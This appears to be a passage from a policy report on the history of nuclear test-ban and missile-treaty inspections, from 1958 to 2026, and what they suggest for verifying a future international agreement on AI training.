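Companies would lose fewer trade secrets than the access suggests. These runs are smaller than those of recent leading models, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban allows. They must also use only methods on an approved list, so they would contain few secret methods to protect, though the companies' data would still be exposed.

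Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. That rule guards against theft by an inspector, but inspectors can still remember what they see. The same article also requires the host to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished one, so the weights would still leave the building. Both governments appoint the body's head, and the body shares information about declared runs with both of them. The article calls for "robust security practices" at the body and leaves the details of the monitoring to an annex.

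## The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 and the Soviet refusal of on-site inspection

During the test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963, American, British and Soviet diplomats argued over whether machines could replace some human inspectors, which is also an eventual goal of the MIRI draft treaty. The Soviet Union was willing to let foreigners help install sealed instruments on its soil, but it would accept no more than three inspections a year. The United States first asked for 20 and came down to seven. In August 1963 the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because only those seemed to need inspectors.

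### Earthquakes that looked like explosions

Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air by its sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, but a deep underground explosion may produce only a tremor, and earthquakes produce tremors all the time. When scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to police a test ban, they had data from only one contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American shot in Nevada in September 1957.

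*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute, describes how the conference chose its monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, or listening stations. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of shocks as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of shocks equal to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining ambiguous events, which Soviet experts expected to number about 20 a year and American experts about 100.

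The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward jolt, while an earthquake pulls the ground down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that a technician could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the suspected country. An inspecting party would have the same reason not to rely on an AI inspector that only the host controlled.

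The conference did not decide who would staff the posts or who would order an inspection. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, traces the quarrel that followed. The Soviet side wanted the host country to provide most of the staff and wanted what amounted to a veto over each inspection. The West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically.

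### A demand built on a mistake

In October 1958, just before the three powers suspended testing, the United States carried out another series of underground explosions. American officials concluded from the data that small explosions were much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the number later turned out to be about zero.

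Soviet scientists correctly challenged the American estimates of how often small earthquakes occurred. But the Air Force's work was so secret, Burr and Montford write, that several years passed before anyone found the error. In the meantime, the error shaped policy. In July 1959 the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told President Eisenhower that catching a series of small tests would mean inspecting every event equal to half a kiloton or more, about 1,715 a year.

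A second problem was deliberate concealment. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off an explosion in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling. Hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equal to a cube 100 metres on each side. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. When American engineers planned a cavity for a decoupled shot of a tenth of a kiloton, they expected to need a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it.

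The theory was sound, and Soviet scientists admitted this in private while denying it in public sessions. It was less clear that any government could dig such a hole unnoticed. Daley points out that opponents of a ban could pick the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treat any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

In a letter to Eisenhower in May 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed getting round the veto by agreeing in advance on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that nobody had to vote on each one. He suggested that "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a sobering effect. The United States responded in February 1960 by proposing a treaty that exempted underground tests below magnitude 4.75, then thought to equal about 20 kilotons, and included a quota that came to about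 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and a planned summit in Paris collapsed. Two months later, Moscow offered three inspections a year without a veto. Testing resumed in September 1961, and Moscow withdrew the offer that November. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviets said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies".

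### The sealed stations

At a 1962 Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting of scientists from East and West, three Americans and three Soviets proposed sealed automatic seismic stations as a compromise. People soon called them "black boxes". The Federation of American Scientists described them in its newsletter as unmanned stations in the main earthquake areas, with sealed recording equipment under some form of supervision, either international or by the other side.

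A sealed, unmanned seismic station dealt with two objections. The seal made it hard for the host to switch the wires, and without a resident foreign crew, the station could not also serve as a spy post. In November 1962 the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Moscow assumed manned stations would be used for espionage. The sealed station was also much easier for a host to accept than an AI inspector in a data center would be, because a seismometer records only how the ground moves, while the inspector would read the host's actual work.

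Moscow largely accepted the use of automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on Soviet territory. Soviet negotiators first offered them as a replacement for both manned foreign stations and inspectors. They then named three possible sites and agreed that foreigners could help install the equipment. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy, also accepting inspection in principle, at two or three visits a year. Kennedy asked for different locations for two of the stations, and Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963.

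The two governments discussed the details in New York that month. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* includes an American paper on what a station might contain. Each station would have seismometers for fast and slow vibrations, a clock, a means of calibration and a recorder that could store two or three months of data. Couriers from the other side would collect the records every couple of months. The paper described ten possible stations in the United States, most of them beside existing American ones. Their main purpose would be to show that the data from the host's own stations were genuine.

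The modest role of automatic stations helps to explain why Washington also wanted inspectors. Rusk did not believe that a station could, by itself, distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. Better recordings would settle some doubtful cases, but for the rest the only proof was radioactive debris, which someone had to drill for at the site. At a meeting on 29 September 1962, Kennedy complained that a Soviet proposal amounted to "an unpoliced moratorium for three years", and one of his advisers, Llewellyn Thompson, asked whether automatic stations would change that (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition).

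The two sides also disagreed on the number of stations. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Soviet diplomats that three were too few, though he thought this gap was smaller than the one over inspections. By the end of January the Americans thought seven might be enough, while the Soviets still offered three.

By limiting the number of automatic seismic stations on its territory, Moscow would have given foreign inspectors more ground to search, because seismologists need stations close to an event to work out where it happened. In December 1961 American instruments placed a test in New Mexico 130 kilometres underground, a depth that would have marked it as an earthquake, when it had taken place at about 350 metres. In 1961, when Washington expected to have 19 well-equipped international stations in the Soviet Union, it had proposed that inspectors search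 an area of 200 or 500 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The American paper put the area at 700 to 800 square kilometres if there were only a few automatic stations.

Foster also told the Soviet side that better data would reduce the number of unidentified events, and therefore of inspections. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, asked for specific values. Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and said that political judgments were also involved. The minutes record no offer of a fixed ratio, such as one fewer inspection for every two additional stations, though such an offer might have given Moscow a reason to accept more machines.

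### What had Washington offered?

Khrushchev said he had changed his mind about inspections because the American negotiator Arthur Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October 1962 that Washington would accept two to four inspections. The official American position was eight to ten, down from 12 to 20. Dean denied mentioning so small a number. No American record of the conversation exists, but the interpreter supported Dean.

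The story became exaggerated as it was repeated. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) responded to Kuznetsov's claim that Dean had offered three automatic stations and three inspections. In April, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* instructed American diplomats in Moscow to explain, if the question came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections.

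If Khrushchev believed that he had met the American demand, the request for eight to ten inspections would have looked like bad faith, and he would have had trouble explaining a further concession to his colleagues. But his negotiators had already offered three in July 1960, more than two years before Dean's conversation, so the misunderstanding can explain his anger better than it explains his choice of three.

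The United States kept reducing the number of inspections it asked for. Kennedy authorised Foster to settle for five inspections in the January talks, and he was willing to consider five or six if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. TIME's chronology dates the public American figure of seven to February. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

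### How much four more inspections would have added

By then, new American research had cut the estimated number of ambiguous events of magnitude 4.75 or above in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. If the Soviet Union held one secret test in a year with 15 ambiguous events, including the test, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 20% chance of including the right site and seven would have a 47% chance. With ten events, the chances would be 30% and 70%. The four additional inspections would therefore add between 27 and 40 percentage points.

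Seven inspections were thus much better than three, but by the standard the Americans used in 1960, they no longer needed seven. Their quota of 20 came from a plan to inspect 20% of the ambiguous events above magnitude 4.75, which they then put at about 100 a year. Twenty percent of 10 to 15 events is two or three inspections, which is what Khrushchev offered. Richards and Zavales say the original proportion was probably 30%, which would make it three to five.

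American officials could reply that the treaty had changed. Their draft of August 1962 dropped the magnitude threshold and banned all underground tests, so smaller shocks mattered too. The revised estimates put the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union at about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4. If the same share of the smaller ones was ambiguous, there would be roughly 43 to 64 ambiguous events a year above magnitude 4, and probably more, because weak signals are harder to classify. The next table shows the chance of visiting the site of one secret test under several estimates.

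| Ambiguous events a year | Basis | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Low estimate of 1962, magnitude 4.75 and above | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 15 | High estimate of 1962, magnitude 4.75 and above | 20% | 47% | 100% |
| 60 | Rough extension to magnitude 4 | 5% | 12% | 33% |
| 100 | Estimate behind the American quota of 1960 | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 500 | Romney's highest figure in 1959, including China | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4% |

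The dispute over three or seven inspections a year mattered most if the true number of ambiguous events was among the lowest in the table. If it was among the highest, neither quota offered much chance of catching a single test.

Inspectors would have used clues to choose sites rather than picking them at random. American intelligence could look for signs of digging, and CIA director Allen Dulles told colleagues in 1959 that moved earth was fairly easy to spot. The statistician John Tukey was working on ways to choose the most useful sites. If such clues narrowed 15 events to five serious suspects, three inspections would have a 60% chance of reaching the right one, and seven would be more than enough to check all five. Good intelligence therefore made the extra four visits less valuable and Khrushchev's offer more attractive than it looked.

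There were other reasons for a larger quota. Foster told the Soviet diplomats that inspectors would have to save one visit until almost the end of the year, because the host could test freely once the quota ran out. With a quota of three, that left only two visits for the other months. An inspection could also fail. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in 1959 that an on-site inspection had a "very small" probability of success. If a team found the evidence only half the time, seven random visits among 15 events would have about a 23% chance of catching one secret test, and three visits would have a 10% chance.

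But a state that wanted to develop a new weapon would probably need several tests. If three of 15 events were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 52% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have an 88% chance. No seismologist could say what chance of exposure would deter the Soviet government, and Daley treats both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable.

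### Why Moscow refused

The simplest explanation for the refusal is that the Soviet Union had military secrets to hide. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was probably thinking mainly of missiles. He had boasted about Soviet rockets when only a handful could reach the United States, and by late 1961 American satellite photographs had largely exposed the bluff. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, had also given the West highly significant information about the country's strategic position before the KGB caught him in 1962.

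So by 1963 inspectors would have given the Americans less new information about the missiles than three years earlier. They would also have had little chance to look around, because the United States had offered to hold most inspections in a part of Siberia with few earthquakes, restrict travel to the site, let Soviet observers accompany the team, and agree on special arrangements for sensitive areas. These terms were an early form of managed access. When Western negotiators again offered safeguards against espionage in July 1963, Khrushchev compared the offer to a cat's promise to leave the bacon alone.

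His suspicion had some basis. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how important it was to the West to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and Burr and Montford find that the wish to open up Soviet society significantly influenced American thinking about inspection. An official who reads or guesses at such remarks has reason to doubt that the other side wants only to check compliance. Plans for the control posts could look just as suspicious. A Pentagon-sponsored estimate of 1960 put the cost of the posts in the Soviet Union at between $1 billion and $5 billion, partly because it assumed that the United States would build large airfields there. American officials rejected the study a few weeks later.

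A general habit of secrecy may have mattered as much as any particular secret. In January 1963 Fedorenko handed Foster a list of 73 permanent Soviet seismic stations and agreed to send data from some or all of them to an international center. Moscow was willing to share measurements and accept sealed instruments, but it treated each additional visit by foreigners as a serious concession. Burr and Montford link the refusal to the closed character of Soviet society. Soviet leaders did not accept regular foreign inspection of sensitive military sites until 1987.

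Yet Khrushchev did offer some visits, which he would hardly have done if he were convinced that all inspectors were spies. The offer looks more like an attempt to accept inspection in principle while allowing as few visits as possible. Soviet negotiators insisted that the number was a political matter. They cut their offer from three to none in 1961, then raised it to two or three in 1962. Foster complained that they had not responded to American proposals on how to choose events for inspection or how large an area to search. That may have been a bargaining tactic, or Moscow may not have expected the inspections to take place.

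Some Soviet officials may not have wanted the ban at all. The United States had tested far more often, and one Soviet diplomat cited this in September 1961 to explain why his government had resumed testing. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy in 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably favor the United States, because it would slow weapons development on both sides while the Americans were ahead. A Soviet general could have reached the same conclusion, and if so, objecting to inspection was a convenient way to reject a treaty the Soviets did not want.

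No single motive for the Soviet refusal fits all the evidence, most of which comes from American files and from a memoir that Khrushchev dictated after losing power. Fear of foreigners on Soviet soil best explains why he was more willing to accept unmanned seismic stations than inspectors. But a government looking for an excuse could also have accepted the stations safely, knowing that Washington would consider them insufficient.

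### The opponents in Washington

American opponents of a ban had their own reasons to keep the inspection standard high. In June 1959 officials discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year, which some believed would very probably catch any violation. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, suggested that even 100 was not quite enough. Christian Herter, Rusk's predecessor as secretary of state, was content with an "imperfect" system that would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate demanded an ironclad one.

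The same division persisted under Kennedy. On 31 January 1963, the day the New York talks ended, the physicist Edward Teller told a group of Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. In March, Romney told a congressional committee that decoupling could reduce a signal by a factor of 200. McNamara answered the critics that the United States would be in more danger without a treaty, as other countries developed nuclear weapons, than with one the Soviet Union might violate.

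The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, objected to the quality of inspection, but they also had an objection that more inspectors could not have answered. They argued in April 1963 that only an energetic test program in all environments could give the United States superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. Their testimony could also have led the Senate to reject a treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority there.

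Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based partly on interviews with participants, notice a similar ambivalence in American policy towards international control in general. The United States imagined a world of stronger international institutions but was very reluctant to give up any of its own sovereignty. In the test-ban talks it offered to accept an equal quota of inspections on its own territory, although Eisenhower's advisers had foreseen difficulties in carrying out such a treaty at home.

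The two sides came close to a deal in the spring of 1960, when the main issues left for the planned summit were the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. In early 1963 the gap between Kennedy's private minimum and Khrushchev's maximum was only two inspections a year. If the number had been the only obstacle, the two leaders, who had just come through the Cuban missile crisis, could probably have split the difference.

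Khrushchev never offered more than three inspections a year, and the two sides had not agreed on inspection procedures. Richards and Zavales judge that Congress would not have supported a comprehensive ban even with a quota acceptable to Moscow. Burr and Montford likewise think that other problems would have blocked a compromise. Kennedy and Khrushchev might conceivably have agreed on four inspections, but it is hard to see how Kennedy would have won Senate approval.

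### The treaty without inspectors

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which removed the need for inspection. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, raised a comprehensive ban again in Moscow on 15 July, but Khrushchev withdrew all his concessions on inspections. The negotiators finished a treaty of five short articles ten days later. It does not mention verification, because each side expected to detect violations with its own instruments, known as national technical means. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs obtained promises of an extensive underground test program and better monitoring of Soviet tests.

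The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the following three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The equivalent for an AI agreement would be a ban covering only what satellites can see, with the forbidden work moving into buildings that inspectors may not enter.

Those tests also gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. The direction of first motion proved unreliable, because background noise often hid it. A better method compared waves that travel along the Earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger than an explosion's. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring methods had reached the standard Washington wanted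 in 1963, although the existing network would have needed extra stations to detect events reliably in Europe and Asia.

The failed talks had helped bring about the funding for this progress. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel set up during the dispute over the test data recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, and the government provided money on that scale. If it had done so five years earlier, the negotiators might have known that they were arguing over far fewer ambiguous events. Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they set the number of inspections before researchers know how often an AI inspector mistakes a legitimate workload for a violation.

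## American and Soviet inspectors at missile factories, 1987 to 2001

In 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Twenty-five years later, the Soviet government let American officers live beside a missile factory and measure what left it. The factory was in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and was still assembling missiles that could reach the United States. On the day the Americans arrived in July 1988, Soviet officers arrived in Utah to monitor the gate of an American rocket plant.

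The United States and the Soviet Union posted inspectors at each other's missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

### How Moscow changed its mind

The first concession came in Stockholm in September 1986, when 35 states, including both superpowers, agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance. A state that suspected another of hiding one could send up to four inspectors, and the host could not refuse. The inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and inspect for 48 hours, from the ground or the air. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had once offered, and military installations stayed closed to them.

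Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that every strong system for checking nuclear agreements grew out of a weaker one. He points out that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. The Stockholm agreement, which was not about nuclear weapons, also fits this pattern.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted arms agreements quickly. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him in February 1987 to stop making limits on long-range weapons and missile defences a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Yakovlev's reasons were mostly about American politics. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened President Reagan, and Yakovlev argued that only a large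 Soviet initiative would produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed the next day.

In March the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviet Union accepted, which surprised the Americans. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised the subject in Moscow in April, Gorbachev offered more inspection than the United States was prepared for.

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, saw the new Soviet position as a symbol of growing trust. But Moscow also had less to lose from inspection than before. Khrushchev had feared that visitors would discover how few missiles he had, and by 1987 nobody doubted the size of the Soviet arsenal. Most of the sites held weapons that the treaty would destroy, so inspectors would mainly learn the secrets of those missiles. Soviet leaders badly wanted to remove the American missiles, which could hit Soviet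 targets within minutes, and they agreed to destroy 1,846 of their own in exchange for 846 American ones. The host of a data center would risk more, because the data center still holds current models after the inspectors leave.

### Washington gets its way and hesitates

Time reported in 1987 that some American hard-liners had liked the demand for strict inspection because they expected it to make Moscow reject the treaty. The ideas under discussion included inspections at two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors stationed in the other country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* column.

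Once Moscow seemed likely to agree, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, told Time that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections of American facilities would mean. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

In late August the United States reduced its inspection demands. The new plan no longer placed inspectors at missile plants and allowed far fewer surprise visits to suspect sites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The State Department denied that it had softened its position. The earlier deal would have let each side keep 100 warheads, which inspectors would have had to count. Gorbachev had since accepted a complete ban, under which finding a single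 missile would prove a violation.

That reasoning was sound, but other officials told the newspaper that the revision also removed provisions Moscow could have used to spy on Western sites unrelated to arms control. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that the Soviets would use inspection to acquire American technology "not connected in any way with arms agreements". The United States had demanded inspectors for three decades, and now it was raising objections about espionage and exposure. American conservatives attacked the new plan as too weak. An analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained that it did not guarantee the Soviets wouldn't cheat.

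Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, defended the compromise a week after the signing, in a speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that only inspection anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal, offered hope of finding every hidden missile. But he said that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in America was "not in our own interests". He thought the treaty could do without such inspections, because hidden missiles would have little military use unless the Soviets tested them, trained crews and maintained bases, all of which American intelligence could detect.

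This argument does not carry over well to AI. A forbidden model needs no test flights or bases, and its owner can use it inside the building where it was trained.

The final treaty allowed short-notice visits only to places associated with the banned missiles. Inspectors entered through one of two cities in each country, named the site within four hours of landing, and could stay there for up to a day. An American official responsible for carrying out the treaty stressed, in remarks published by the National Academies, that it was not "an anyplace, anytime" system. Because some American missiles were based in allied countries, the United States also needed a separate inspection agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany.

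Factory inspectors came back into the treaty because of a Soviet missile, the SS-25. The August plan assumed that the factories for the banned missiles would close, but Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, would keep building the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Satellites could not tell the two apart. American negotiators insisted on watching the plant and offered access to an American one in return. The Soviets accepted in the last minutes of a session on 24 November. After August, they had reason to expect Washington to drop its demand rather than let Soviet inspectors in, and a senior American official said they had expected this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

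### What the inspectors could see

Negotiators called the arrangement portal monitoring because inspectors watched the plant's gates, or portals, and patrolled its fence but could not enter the plant. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, describes the terms.

| | Votkinsk | Magna, Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Banned products the plant had made | SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23 missiles | Rocket motors for the Pershing II missile |
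| First team, July 1988 | 24 Americans | 21 Soviets |
| Most inspectors allowed at once | 30 | 30 |
| What they could check | Railcars big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile | Vehicles carrying missile stages or cargo above an agreed size |
| How they could check it | Measuring, weighing, X-ray imaging, and opening eight missile canisters a year | Measuring and weighing |
| What stayed closed | The inside of the plant | The inside of the plant |

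The Utah plant had stopped making Pershing motors in 1987, and the United States named it as an inspection site for the sake of reciprocity. Soviet inspectors had little to find there, but the United States had to accept them to get its own inspectors into Votkinsk. Under the treaty, if the Soviet Union went a year without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones, at any time after the second year, both teams would have to leave.

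At Votkinsk, the SS-25 was hard to tell from the SS-20 because it left the factory in a canister of about the same size and weight, and the first stages of the two missiles were also alike. The clearest differences inside the canister were that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and that the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. Negotiators therefore used this 20-centimetre difference to tell the missiles apart. Nobody has found a comparable measurement that separates a permitted AI workload from a forbidden one.

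Opening eight randomly chosen canisters a year gave some protection. If the plant had shipped a hypothetical 80 missiles a year and ten of them had been disguised SS-20s, the Americans would have had about a 67% chance of opening at least one. With only one disguised missile, the chance would have been 10%. X-raying every missile would close that gap, and Soviet negotiators themselves had proposed letting the Americans use imaging devices.

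The host country controlled much of what happened around the gate. About 30 Americans lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres, asked permission a day in advance to leave it, and went out only with escorts. Soviet officials had to approve the American X-ray machine's technical documents, then the machine itself and its operating procedures. American officials likewise examined the Soviet monitoring building at the airport before it went to Magna. An AI inspector would have to pass the same kind of check, but nobody yet knows how to examine a large model for hidden behavior.

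### The CargoScan dispute

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was the last part of the system to be ready. A railcar would pass slowly through it, and the image would show the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready in February. The Soviets disagreed and raised questions about storing images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and safety.

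The Soviets' main objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), was that the X-ray machine should photograph no more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions. The missile, the SS-25, was one of the most modern Soviet weapons. In The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled Soviet worries about which design details the X-ray might reveal and what it might do to the solid fuel.

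On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate, and the Soviets refused the American commander's request to scan it. Both sides agreed to park the car in a building inside the American compound, where Soviet guards and American inspectors watched it together for more than a week. Lifflander writes that the guards put their rifles on the floor and that the two groups threw a foam football to pass the time. The factory already owed $27,000 in fines for late delivery, and its managers asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

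On 9 March the Americans asked the Soviets to open the canister instead, as the treaty allowed. They shone flashlights along the missile, saw three stages and concluded that it appeared to be an SS-25. The missile then left without a scan, over American objections, and others followed. Secretary of State James Baker protested in writing to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the site and agreed on changes to the scanner that met the Soviet concerns and, according to the Americans, did not make it less useful. By the end of March it was scanning missiles.

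The US government called the affair an "ambiguity" in the treaty rather than a violation. Both governments were negotiating a treaty on long-range weapons and had reasons to avoid a larger quarrel. In Washington, opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms were already using the delay to argue that nobody could verify arms control. The Americans could still open a canister, so they had evidence about the missile even while the Soviets kept the machine switched off. An agreement that relied on an AI inspector alone would leave the inspecting party with no evidence if the host raised a similar objection, sincere or not.

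The Soviet complaint was also reasonable. An X-ray machine that can measure a missile's second stage can image other parts of the missile, and the tape would have preserved those images. Designers of later devices tried to solve this problem with information barriers, which measure something secret and display only an agreed result.

### Rivals usually inspect each other

The two superpowers inspected each other's missile factories themselves rather than asking a neutral body to do it. This is the usual arrangement in agreements between two states. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), produced at an event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026, counted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in the centre's database of arms control agreements. Of these, 61 belonged to agreements between two states, and the parties did the checking themselves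 in 58 of them (95%). In agreements among many states, the parties did the checking in 53% of the mechanisms, and either a body set up by the treaty or an existing outside organisation did it in the rest.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) reached the same 95%. They describe the 99 mechanisms as coming from 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues give 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, but it does not affect the percentages, which are based on the number of mechanisms.

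The 95% counts provisions in agreements, not inspections carried out, so thirteen years of inspections at Votkinsk may count no more than a clause nobody used. The 61 bilateral mechanisms are also not 61 independent choices, because the same two superpowers wrote many of them. One encouraging exception is Argentina and Brazil, which had worried about each other's nuclear programs for years. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear material. But relations between the two governments were already improving, so their example is a weak guide for Washington and Beijing.

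Neutral inspectors are more common when a visit amounts to an accusation. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran 9 of the 13 challenge verifications but only 21% of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They say states rarely request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, so they propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically. Their proposal is for a treaty with many members, though. Past practice suggests that in a deal between two rivals, each side would bring its own inspector, human or machine.

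According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Qualified people would therefore be hard to hire and keep, which favors AI inspectors. But AI may change too quickly for any specially designed device to keep up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and CargoScan came into use almost two years after the treaty took effect.

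### How the inspections ended

The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001. START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons, allowed American inspectors to remain at the Votkinsk gate until it expired in December 2009.

By the time the United States accused Russia of building a cruise missile, the 9M729, that exceeded the INF Treaty's range limit, American inspectors no longer had the right to examine it. In December 2018 Russia refused to let them, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). A visit might not have settled the matter, because the two governments disagreed about how far the missile could fly. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, concludes from earlier disputes that resolving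 them often depends more on politics than on technique. The contrast with 1990 supports that view, because the Soviet Union had blocked an inspection that the treaty clearly provided for, and the two sides fixed the problem within a month.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed each country up to eighteen inspections a year in the other. The rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

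Both governments stopped the visits in 2020 because of Covid-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were backing Ukraine, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In the same speech he linked the inspections to Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, which he said NATO specialists had helped to prepare. Whatever his motives, he was expressing the old fear that an inspector's knowledge helps an attacker, which many years of routine visits had not removed.

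The treaty's limits stayed in force for a while after its inspections stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that American officials, relying on national technical means, found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. Intelligence could rule out major cheating but could not settle whether there had been a small violation.

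New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials wanted it to cover China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador answered that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage". In November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen, and the White House announced dialogues on reducing nuclear risks. The discussions did not immediately lead to an arms control agreement (Kang, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

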